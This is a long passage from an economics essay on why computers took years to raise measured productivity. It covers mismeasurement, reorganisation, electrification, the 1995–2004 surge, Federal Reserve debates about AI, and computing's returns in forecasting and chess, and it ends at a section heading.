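In services, it is often unclear what counts as a unit of output. Griliches roughly divided the economy into sectors whose output statisticians could measure reasonably well (farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities) and the rest, including trade, finance, construction and government. The measurable sectors shrank from 49 per cent of the economy in 1947 to 31 per cent in 1990, and more than three quarters of the computers went to the other sectors. When a bank installed cash machines, its customers saved a good deal of time, but almost none of this was counted as output. Griliches had little doubt that such gains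 were real.

Mismeasurement is a good explanation of where the benefits of computers may have gone, but a poor one of the slowdown. Statisticians had already been missing improvements for decades. In 1961 a committee complained about how they handled new products, when the difficult cases were televisions, synthetic fabrics and drugs. A constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period, so the error would have to get much worse to produce a slowdown.

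Griliches suggested that the measurement error had worsened because the hard-to-measure sectors had grown. David reports that he and Moses Abramovitz tested this using deliberately extreme assumptions. They supposed that the price index for private output as a whole overstated inflation by 1.6 percentage points a year, that the entire error came from the hard-to-measure sectors, and that those sectors' indexes had been at fault since the early post-war years. The sectors' average share of private output rose from about 50 per cent in 1947–69 to about 60 per cent in 1969–90, but in their calculation the resulting increase in the overall error explained only 12 per cent of the slowdown. Sichel (1997), in *The Productivity Slowdown*, also found the effect small, even under the assumptions most favourable to Griliches.

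David nevertheless thinks that the error may have grown in a different way. Computers helped firms to bring out new products faster, and official indexes tend to add new products late, after their steepest fall in price. On one rough estimate, new products rose from 9 per cent of the goods in an average American supermarket in 1975 to 46 per cent in 1992. Many of these were presumably minor variations, such as a new flavour of breakfast cereal, and nobody knows how much they benefited consumers. The idea is plausible, but the supermarket figures do not measure the missing output.

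### Waste, rivalry and the returns inside firms

Another possible explanation for slow productivity growth was that managers had bought the wrong computers or didn't know what to do with them. Several studies in the 1980s and early 1990s found that computers earned lower returns than other investments.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt came to the opposite conclusion in 1993, using survey data from 1987 to 1991 on 367 large firms with combined sales of almost $2 trillion. They estimated how each firm's output varied with its labour, ordinary capital and computers, and calculated that an extra dollar of computers added 81 cents a year to output. Subtracting the 24 cents a year that the computers lost in value leaves a return of about 57 per cent, several times what other capital earned.

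The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 40 to 120 cents, so the lower end is close to the 37 cents at which computers would have been an ordinary investment. Well-run firms may also have bought more computers than badly run ones, in which case part of the return came from better management. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms were wasting most of the money they spent on computers. High returns in firms are also consistent with Oliner and Sichel's finding that computers contributed little to growth in the whole economy, because the stock of computers was still small. Using the 81 cents in their calculation raised the contribution to only 0.35 percentage points a year.

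High returns for each firm do not rule out rivalry as an explanation for slow productivity growth, however. Suppose two brokerages compete for the same customers and one buys faster computers. It wins business from the other, so its computers look very profitable. The other then buys the same machines and wins the business back. Together they now serve the same customers at a higher cost. A survey of firms would show a high return on computers even though the national statistics showed no gain. Griliches raised this possibility for the securities industry, which had expanded greatly because of cheap information processing. It was unclear whether the public was getting more from the industry or firms were just competing harder for the same profits. Rivalry is less convincing as an explanation for the whole economy, because such competition usually also lowers prices or improves service, as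 it did with airline reservations.

The most useful finding from the firm surveys was that computers contributed more to output over several years than over one. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed about 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in their computers with changes in their output. Over a single year, computers made a positive but modest contribution, about what an ordinary investment would bring, according to the version of the study published in 2003. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Computers do not get better with age, so firms must have been doing something else in the meantime. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that they were mostly reorganising, by changing who does which job, who makes decisions and how the firm deals with its suppliers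 and customers.

### From the steam shaft to a motor on each machine

Paul David argued in *Computer and Dynamo* and in a much-cited 1990 article that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electric dynamos. Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, but by the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, written after David's death, adds that only 3 per cent of homes had electric light.

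Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes older factories in which a single steam engine or water wheel turned a set of iron or steel shafts. The shafts were about three inches thick, hung from the ceiling, and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to the machines below, and more belts passed through holes in the ceiling to drive the floors above. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill the drip oilers, which numbered in the thousands in a large plant.

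At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This made sense where a river some distance away could generate cheap power, but it didn't change the work on the factory floor.

From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors, so a department could run overtime without turning the shafts in all the others. Factories could place machines for related jobs together, and new buildings could have wings that a steam shaft would not easily have reached. Factories typically saved 20 to 25 per cent on coal, but fuel was usually no more than 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the savings hardly affected the price of the goods.

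The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. This was expensive because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest work, whereas a shared motor needed only enough power for the group's average load. Total motor capacity could therefore be five to seven times higher. But removing the shafts allowed lighter roofs and overhead cranes, and owners could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them and move one without stopping the others. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. This figure is probably somewhat high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors and was repeating satisfied customers' accounts.

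These gains took another twenty years to reach the national figures. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The delay occurred mainly because the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts had little to gain by tearing it down, and the full benefits of separate motors required a new layout, preferably on a single storey. Grid power also became much cheaper only after about 1914.

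Factory productivity also rose in the 1920s for reasons other than electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, kept workers for longer and had more reason to use them efficiently. David and Wright treat this as a separate cause that happened to coincide with electrification. The 1920s were also a good time to raise money for new factories.

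An office that put a computer on every desk but kept sending the same forms through the same departments was in much the same position as the mill at Taftville. The comparison helps explain why a useful machine might do little for productivity for years, but it is much less helpful for predicting when the gains will arrive. About forty years passed between the first factory motor, in 1883, and the surge of the 1920s. The same delay would put the gains from computers in the 1990s if counted from the first business computers of the early 1950s, but in the 2010s if counted from the microprocessor of 1971. David called himself a cautious optimist, and warned that such a transition usually takes decades and might not pay off at all.

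### The J-curve

Reorganisation costs money long before it brings any benefit, and national accounts mostly ignore what it creates. Statisticians count a new warehouse as output, but if a firm's staff put the same effort into learning a new system or redesigning how orders move through the firm, statisticians count their hours and not the resulting know-how. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how this omission affects measured productivity.

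The staff of a hypothetical firm make 100 units a year. For two years, they spend 5 per cent of their time on training and redesign instead of production. They then return to production full time, and the better methods yield two extra units a year. Their total working hours stay the same throughout, and the example excludes the cost of the computers.

| Year | Goods | Value of training and redesign | Growth in measured output per hour | Growth if both counted |
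|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 102 | 0 | +7.4% | +2% |
| 4 | 102 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The firm's measured productivity dips and then climbs past where it started, roughly in the shape of a J. The firm invested 10 units' worth of effort in know-how and got back 2 units a year, a return of 20 per cent. Under the standard accounts, statisticians attribute those 2 units to total factor productivity (TFP) because they never recorded the investment that produced them. If they had counted the know-how as capital, they would have found no change in TFP in any year.

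Across an economy, some firms are still training staff while others are already benefiting. Official figures miss this investment in training, so they understate growth while the investment is rising quickly and overstate it later, when the benefits of past investment outweigh the effort going into new projects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that if the accounts had included the hidden investment that went with research, software and computers, TFP at the end of 2004 would have been 11.3 per cent above the official figure. Software had a larger effect than hardware. Spread evenly over the years since 1973, the gap comes to about 0.35 percentage points of growth a year. This is roughly as much as the highest estimates of computers' own contribution, but no more than a fifth of the fall in TFP growth between the post-war decades and 1988–96. The estimate also depends on inferring the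 value of this hidden investment from the stock-market value of firms that own a lot of computers and software, and share prices also reflect investors' moods.

### What the figures could settle by 1995

More than one of these explanations can be true, and David complains that economists treated them as rivals for too long. But they imply different patterns of productivity growth over time.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
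|---|---|
| Computers were too small a share of income | A contribution that grows slowly, in step with that share |
| Statisticians missed the output | Low official growth for as long as the statistics stay the same, concentrated in services |
| Firms wasted the machines | Low returns inside firms until managers learn better or stop buying |
| Firms used them against each other | High returns inside firms, but never a matching gain for the whole economy |
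| Gains waited on reorganisation | Small gains at first, larger ones after some years, then faster growth in many industries |
| The accounts left out know-how (the J-curve) | Measured growth that is too low early on and too high later |

Some of these explanations could already be tested. The national accounts showed that income from computers was a tiny share of the total, which was enough to explain why their direct contribution to growth was hard to see. Surveys of firms made it unlikely that businesses were generally wasting their money on computers. Productivity growth had stayed weakest in construction, finance and other services, as one would expect if statisticians were missing output there. But the growth of the service sector could not account for most of the slowdown, and more detailed figures showed that productivity growth had also slowed in well-measured industries.

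The rivalry and reorganisation explanations were much harder to tell apart. Both predict that computers will be profitable for firms while national productivity growth disappoints, and they differ only in that reorganisation predicts an eventual recovery. The larger gains over five to seven years favour reorganisation, though a firm that kept taking customers from its competitors would show the same pattern. The J-curve explanation could not be tested at the time, because nobody was recording how much firms spent on changing the way they worked.

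The sharpest disagreement was about future productivity growth. Oliner and Sichel expected no great pickup, because hardware and software would probably remain a small part of the capital stock even if purchases kept growing fast. David thought a strong resurgence was possible once firms had reorganised. The national figures in 1995 were equally compatible with both views, and only the faster growth of the following years tested them.

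## The productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 and its end

American productivity growth recovered after 1995, as David had thought possible and Oliner and Sichel had not expected. Growth in output per hour in nonfarm business rose from about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, puts the average for the whole surge, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, at around 3 per cent a year. That is about the same as in the post-war decades and twice the 1.5 per cent of the slow periods before and after the surge.

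The dates of the surge are clear only in hindsight. Year-on-year productivity growth has ranged from minus 2 to 7 per cent, so a couple of good years are weak evidence of a lasting speed-up. Professional forecasters took several years to recognise the speed-up fully, and several more to recognise that it had ended.

### Where the extra growth came from

Cheaper computers can raise national productivity through both the firms that make them and the firms that buy them. Computer makers become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity (TFP). Buyers give each worker more equipment, and if they also find better ways of working, TFP rises in their industries too.

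Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, returned to their earlier calculation, this time including software and communication equipment. They split the rise in productivity growth between the two halves of the 1990s, about 1 percentage point a year, roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | almost 0.5 |
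| Greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | less than 0.05 |
| Everything else, mainly TFP in other industries | the rest, about 0.3 |

Buying and making IT account for about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth. Quality-adjusted investment in computers more than quadrupled in four years, and the contribution of all IT capital to output growth rose from about 0.5 percentage points a year to 1.1.

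As in their earlier study, Oliner and Sichel assume that computers earned an ordinary return after covering their loss of value. To earn that return in 1997, a personal computer had to bring in 68 per cent of its value in a year. If many computers earned less, Oliner and Sichel credit too much growth to investment and too little to TFP. But TFP growth outside the computer industry also rose in these years, which would be unexpected if firms had been wasting money on a large scale.

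Oliner and Sichel inferred computer makers' efficiency gains from prices. If chips get much cheaper while chipmakers' own costs stay the same, the chipmakers must be getting more efficient or they would go out of business. Prices can also fall because demand is weak, but that should squeeze profits, and Intel's profit margin rose from 20 per cent in 1990–95 to 25 per cent in 1996–99. By this estimate, computer making produced nearly two-fifths of the TFP growth in American business in the late 1990s, though it accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of business output. One reason for caution is that Nordhaus's series does not show computing costs falling faster after 1995.

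Other economists using similar data got different estimates for computer hardware alone. Oliner and Sichel put its contribution to output growth at about 0.6 percentage points a year. Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, got more than 0.8 by assuming that an old computer stays fully useful until its owner scraps it. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they measured a broader economy that included the services of people's own homes and cars. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, got a negative number because he assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work and that in a boom the disruption outweighs the benefit. Oliner and Sichel doubt this because it implies that spending on training and support would fall sharply after the boom, and even old computer systems need a lot of support.

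People already disagreed about whether the faster growth would last. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) describes "new economy" enthusiasts who thought IT had raised productivity growth permanently, and sceptics who saw a run of favourable but temporary events. Growth in total output had risen by nearly 2 percentage points since the early 1990s, but Jorgenson and Stiroh attribute part of that to a surge in hours worked, which raises output but not output per hour.

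### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that the surge came almost entirely from computer manufacturing. Oliner and Sichel reproduce his arithmetic. From 1972 to 1995, output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1 per cent a year, and computers made up 0.9 per cent of business output. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.23 percentage points to national productivity growth. After 1995, growth of 35.1 per cent and a share of 1.5 per cent give 0.53 points. The increase of 0.3 points equalled Gordon's first estimate of the whole improvement in the trend, which left none of it to attribute to the use of computers at work.

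Gordon's estimate of the trend was so low because it excluded the effect of the business cycle. In a boom, firms work their existing staff harder, so output per hour rises temporarily. With revised data, Gordon raised the estimated improvement in the trend to 0.5 points, which allowed for some improvement in other industries. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), Gordon still placed the revival in durable manufacturing, about 12 per cent of the economy, and found hardly any sign of it elsewhere.

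Gordon was right that a tiny industry had an outsized effect. Jorgenson (2015), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth*, finds that productivity gains over the whole post-war period came disproportionately from industries that produce IT. Gordon's claim about the rest of the economy has held up less well. By 2001, according to Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, economists were coming to agree that both making and using IT had contributed substantially to the surge. Stiroh compared industries and found that productivity growth had increased more in those that used IT most heavily than in the rest.

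The recession of 2001 was a better test of whether the boom had inflated measured productivity growth. If so, growth should have dropped when the boom ended. Instead, it stayed at around 3 per cent or above until 2004, even though the dot-com crash had sharply reduced IT investment. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh found in 2007 that IT had been central to the surge before 2000 but less so afterwards, when more of the gain came from total factor productivity in other industries. This later gain could be a delayed benefit of computers bought in the 1990s, which firms were still learning to use, or the result of ordinary cost-cutting after the crash. Economists cannot separate the two using national figures.

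### Shops and warehouses

The McKinsey Global Institute found in *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000* (2001) that six of 59 sectors accounted for almost all of the net speed-up in productivity growth: retailing, wholesaling, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In retailing, growth in output per hour rose from 2 per cent a year in 1987–95 to 6.3 per cent in 1995–99, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the speed-up in the whole economy.

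Walmart accounted for much of the productivity growth in general merchandise. A shop without networked computers has to send staff round the shelves to count stock, guess what will sell and post or telephone an order. The supplier has to guess too, so both keep spare stock in warehouses, where workers unload it, store it and later load it on to another lorry. Walmart's tills scanned the barcode on each item and sent the sales figures to headquarters over the company's own satellite network. Suppliers could see the figures for their own products and plan deliveries to match. At the distribution centres, workers moved many goods straight from an incoming lorry to an outgoing one without storing them first. These changes let Walmart supply customers with far more goods for the same hours of work.

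The scanners and the network would have achieved much less on their own. Walmart also built very large shops, which need fewer staff for each dollar of sales, and kept its prices steady instead of constantly running promotions, so demand was easier to predict. McKinsey reported that the company had 9 per cent of the market in 1987 and sold 40 per cent more per employee than its competitors. By 1995 it had 27 per cent of the market and its lead in sales per employee was 48 per cent. Its rivals then copied its methods and raised their productivity by 28 per cent in four years, while Walmart raised its own by another 22 per cent.

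The gains appeared late in national statistics partly because Walmart, which had most of the important ideas in the 1980s, was then too small to affect the average. Productivity growth jumped when Walmart had become large and its threatened competitors were catching up. Such growth tends to end, because a competitor can replace an old ordering system with a modern one only once. McKinsey also found that hotels and retail banks had spent heavily on IT without comparable improvement, and concluded that competition and new management methods had mattered as much as the technology.

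### American-owned firms in Britain

Businesses in Europe could buy the same computers at similar prices, yet productivity growth there did not speed up after 1995. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen looked for the reason in official records of thousands of workplaces in Britain. Some belonged to American multinationals, some to other foreign multinationals and some to British firms. All of them operated under British law and had British customers and workers, so any difference between them was unlikely to come from the country itself.

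The American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers than the others, and the gap was widest in the industries behind the American surge, such as retailing and wholesaling. The comparison with other multinationals matters because large international companies tend to be better run than local ones, whatever their home country. Bloom and colleagues also checked whether American firms had simply bought the best British workplaces, by following workplaces that changed hands. They found that computers became more productive after a takeover by an American firm, but not after one by a multinational from another country.

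They then matched data on firms' computers across Europe with interviews with managers about how they ran their companies. American firms were quicker to promote and reward good workers and to move or dismiss poor ones, and this accounted for most of their advantage with IT. This is only a correlation, and firms that manage people strictly may have other strengths that the interviews didn't cover. Still, the takeover evidence is hard to explain unless something about American management mattered. New software often changes who does which job, so a company that can reassign people easily will get more out of it.

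### A slowdown that began before the financial crisis

John Fernald of the San Francisco Fed showed in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015) that productivity growth had slowed around 2004, several years before the financial crisis of 2008. Many people had blamed the crisis for the weak growth that followed it, because banks had stopped lending, firms had stopped investing, and research budgets had suffered. Fernald's measure of TFP allows for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, which makes it easier to tell a change in the trend from the effects of the business cycle.

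Fernald found the slowdown mainly in industries that made IT or used it intensively, the same ones that had led the surge. To him this looked like a return to normal after almost a decade of exceptional gains. The housing bubble might also have slowed productivity by drawing workers and money into unproductive building and finance, but the slowdown was not specific to those industries or to the states where house prices had risen most. The financial crisis came too late to have started the decline, though it may well have made matters worse afterwards, because firms that invest less give their workers less to work with.

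Output per hour grew by only about 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, even though new computing technology kept arriving. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, and Apple introduced the iPhone a year later. Within a decade most adults had a smartphone, and a new company could rent in minutes the computing capacity that had once taken months to install.

Growth might have been even lower without these technologies, but they probably changed work less than the first networks had. A firm that moved its records from its own servers to rented ones saved money, but its staff often worked as before, like those in the mill that replaced its steam engine with one large motor. Smartphones helped delivery drivers and repair crews, but people used them mostly for personal purposes. Computer makers were also adding less to growth, because chip prices were falling more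 slowly and more of the manufacturing had moved abroad.

### Free goods and the missing three trillion dollars

Another reply was that the slowdown was an illusion. National accounts mostly value things at their price, so a free map on a phone adds almost nothing to measured output and may reduce it if people stop buying paper maps. Search engines, online video and social networks were also free to use, so on this view productivity may have grown as fast as ever and statisticians had missed it.

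In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated how much output the official statistics would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3 per cent a year in 2005–2015. Over eleven years, that difference compounds to more than 17 per cent. In the 2015 economy of about $18 trillion, this was at least $3 trillion a year. Syverson compared this with existing estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers beyond what they paid for it. Most were far smaller, and even the largest, which put a money value on the time people spent online, was less than a third of the $3 trillion.

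Syverson's other tests also suggested that unmeasured output did not explain the slowdown. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no bigger in those that made or used more IT. If the missing output had come from the American industries that produce digital goods and services, those industries would have had to grow several times as fast as official figures showed. National income should also exceed measured output if firms pay staff to make things they then give away. Syverson found such a gap, but it opened before 2004 and came from high profits, not wages.

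Later evidence casts some doubt on the comparison of sums. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported in 2019 that the median person in their online survey would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Multiplying that by about 250 million American adults gives more than $4 trillion. But search engines and email were already in wide use by 2004, so much of their value dates from the surge. The statistics for earlier decades also leave out what people would have demanded to give up television, antibiotics or running water, and a fair comparison would have to count that too. As with the slowdown of the 1970s, measurement error could explain the one after 2004 only if it had grown much worse.

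Correcting for measurement error in computer hardware makes the slowdown larger. David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that official figures had understated improvements in IT hardware in both periods. The correction raises growth more during the surge than after it, because the United States made more of its own hardware before 2004. Free goods do not explain the slowdown in output per hour, though they have made people better off in ways it does not measure.

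### Acceleration or a level effect

Productivity growth rose by about one and a half percentage points after 1995, stayed near the new rate for nine years and then fell back. Nine years of growth at 3 per cent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would have been. The country kept that gain, but its productivity afterwards grew no faster than it had before the surge. On this evidence, IT had a large effect on the level of productivity but no lasting effect on its growth rate, and some of the 14 per cent had other causes.

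The growth accounting also shows why the surge was unlikely to last. A fourfold rise in computer investment over four years is growth of more than 40 per cent a year. Firms could keep that up only if prices kept falling steeply or they spent an ever larger share of their budgets on computers. New inventions as useful as networked ordering could have kept productivity growth at 3 per cent, but smartphones and cloud computing did not do so.

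### Greenspan's bet and Warsh's appeal

Policymakers still cite the surge because Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), acted on it before it was visible. By mid-1996 unemployment was falling below 5.5 per cent. The usual reasoning was that employers would have to raise wages, and then prices, so the Fed should raise interest rates to slow the economy. Greenspan thought computers were making workers more productive, so firms could pay them more without charging customers more. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) adds that Greenspan expected workers to hold back on pay demands for fear of losing their jobs to automation.

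Official figures showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 per cent a year later. Greenspan distrusted them because they did not fit with firms' heavy spending on IT. *The AI Moment?* (2026), a speech by San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly, describes the other evidence, which came from executives and from data on individual industries. For example, shops and wholesalers were holding less stock, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to avoid driving empty lorries. At the Fed's rate-setting meeting in September 1996, Greenspan argued that productivity gains not yet visible in the national figures were helping to hold inflation down.

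A substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise rates, but Greenspan persuaded it to keep them at 5.25 per cent. Unemployment fell to 4.7 per cent by the end of 1997, and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, kept drifting down. Revised data showed that productivity growth had risen from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent over the year when it had seemed to collapse.

Greenspan's bet was smaller than its reputation suggests, because he did not cut rates. As inflation fell, holding the rate steady made borrowing more expensive in real terms, and the Fed raised the rate slightly in March 1997. Greenspan was also lucky in some respects. The San Francisco Fed lists deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices among the other reasons for the good results, and Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) adds that baby boomers were reaching their peak working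 years and more women were taking jobs.

Schmedders (2026) recalls in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* that Kevin Warsh, before he became Fed chair in 2026, argued that AI could be a powerful force against inflation. Warsh compared it with the internet boom and suggested that it would allow lower interest rates. He has been more careful in office. At the Jackson Hole conference in August, he treated it as an open question whether AI would bring a significant and sustained rise in productivity, and when (Warsh, 2026, *In Our Time*). A task force would study the matter, but its advice would have no bearing on current decisions. One of its three leaders is Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study of falling research productivity in the chip industry.

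Warsh went further in November, when he said that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth might then stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). The surge of 1995 to 2004 does not support the claim of a lasting effect on growth. Warsh's argument has to rest on AI differing from earlier computing because it would speed up invention itself.

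Several of Warsh's colleagues object that even real productivity gains need not mean low interest rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, points out that permanently faster productivity growth would make firms want to borrow and invest more, which pushes rates up. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed, in Dawn's *'Rising productivity could fuel inflation'*, argues that people who expect to be richer start spending before the extra output exists. Rugaber reports that building data centres has already raised the prices of chips, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Greenspan faced the same problem by 1999, when he worried that soaring technology shares were encouraging people to spend too much.

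In Williams's simulations, when productivity growth rises and people are slow to notice, inflation stays lower for some time because costs fall before wages and spending catch up. If everyone recognises the change at once, the effect on inflation is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The two episodes may therefore also differ in their effect on inflation, since few people foresaw the gains of 1996, whereas investors have been paying for the expected gains from AI for years.

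Some economists also doubt that AI has raised productivity much yet. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says in 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), written for the Chinese news service Yicai, that it is too optimistic to cut rates in the hope of an AI miracle that has not appeared in TFP. Weak productivity figures alone would not have stopped Greenspan, who was right to distrust them. But in his case unemployment was falling and inflation was not rising, which productivity growth missing from the figures could explain. When Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole, inflation was 3.7 per cent, well above the Fed's 2 per cent target, and faster productivity growth would make that harder to explain.

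## Larger computers in weather forecasting, protein science and oil exploration

National productivity figures mix the effects of computers with those of management, interest rates and many other factors. A few fields allow a more direct test because they have records of both their computing power and the quality of their results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered such records for weather forecasting, protein science, oil exploration, chess and Go. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

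### Matching results to computing power

Thompson and colleagues took their weather data from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather agency. They compared the capacity of its supercomputers with the average error in its forecasts of maximum and minimum temperatures. For oil, they compared BP's computing power with the share of its exploratory offshore wells that were not dry. Predictions of protein structure are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely they match the structure found in the laboratory. Chess programs are rated on the Elo system, which also ranks human players, and their computing power is measured by the number of positions they examine per second.

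For each field, Thompson and colleagues then fitted a line of the form

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

The logarithm goes up by 1 each time computing power grows tenfold, so *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature three days ahead | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
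| Temperature seven days ahead | Error 0.30°F smaller | 73% | 18 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |

The share of variation explained measures how close the data points lie to the line. It is the basis for the paper's main claim, that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields.

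The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Over that period, NOAA's computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year, or tenfold every five or six years. At a third of a degree each, the nearly eight tenfold increases account for about 2.6 degrees of the 2.8-degree fall in error.

On this line, computing power that grows by a constant percentage brings the same gain every year. The yearly gain would increase only if that percentage rose. If growth slowed from 50 to 22 per cent a year, the yearly gain would halve. The slowdown in chips after 2004 therefore threatened these fields. They could compensate by buying more chips, but at a higher cost. Thompson and colleagues report that spending on computers rose by orders of magnitude over long periods in all five.

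The data do not show conclusively that the relationship is logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which each 1 per cent of extra computing improves performance by a fixed percentage, and it fits about as well. The improvement ranges from only 0.02 per cent for the seven-day forecast to 0.11 per cent for drilling. In that version the error of a three-day forecast shrinks by about 1.4 per cent a year, which is steady exponential progress, so neither version implies acceleration.

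### Why so much computing buys so little

Chess is the simplest example of why returns to computing diminish. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead, a million. Every further move multiplies the work by ten. Good programs skip most of the hopeless moves, which makes the multiplier smaller, but each further move still multiplies the work.

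Weather forecasting is difficult because small errors grow. Suppose an error in the starting temperatures and winds doubles every two days. Extending a good forecast from six days to eight then requires halving the starting error, and extending it to ten requires halving the error again. Each extra day requires the same proportional improvement in the observations and the model, and each improvement is harder to achieve than the last.

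The scale used to measure performance also matters. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ten times the computing gives a chess program a 242-point lead, which means it should score about four times as many game points as its opponent. Measured by those odds, the program is four times as strong, and the strength of chess programs has grown exponentially. This argument doesn't apply to temperature errors or dry wells, whose units have a plain practical meaning.

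### What a weather model computes

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The computer uses the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate how conditions in each box will change over the next few minutes, given those in the neighbouring boxes. It then updates every box and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the model then used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body with one of the world's best forecasting records. The model had two million columns of boxes, each about 16 kilometres across, and a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps of ten minutes.

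The model has to represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, with a formula that estimates its average effect. Smaller boxes reduce the need for such estimates but require more computation. Halving the horizontal spacing doubles the number of boxes both from north to south and from east to west, so there are four times as many columns. The time step usually has to be halved too, because the calculation can become unstable if air or a pressure wave crosses more than about one box in a single step. Together, these changes multiply the total work by eight. Doubling the number of vertical layers as well multiplies it by 16, the upper figure in *Machine Learning Emulation of Gravity Wave Drag in Numerical Weather Forecasting*.

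The grid spacing of global climate models has shrunk from about 500 kilometres to 5. In *Assessing the scales in numerical weather and climate predictions*, Neumann, Düben and colleagues (2019) estimate that this hundredfold refinement required roughly a millionfold increase in computing power, as the rule of eight predicts. They call the benefits incremental, because even at 5 kilometres modellers could not drop any of the formulas for small-scale processes. They expect a larger benefit at about 1 kilometre, when models can represent big storm clouds directly.

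Forecasters have also used computing power to run the same forecast many times. They start each run from slightly different conditions, all consistent with the observations, and see how far the results spread. If 40 of 50 runs bring rain to London on Friday, the chance of rain is about 80 per cent. The spread helps people judge how far to trust a forecast, but 50 runs can take 50 times as much computing as one.

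The commonly quoted result of this work is one extra day of useful forecast per decade. Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier, and that this pace had lasted for more than three decades. Computing power for forecasting grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, so each extra day coincided with a hundredfold increase. If acceleration means a rising growth rate, weather forecasting did not accelerate in this period. It improved reliably for forty years, as few other fields have, using exponentially growing computing power.

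### How far the correlation shows a cause

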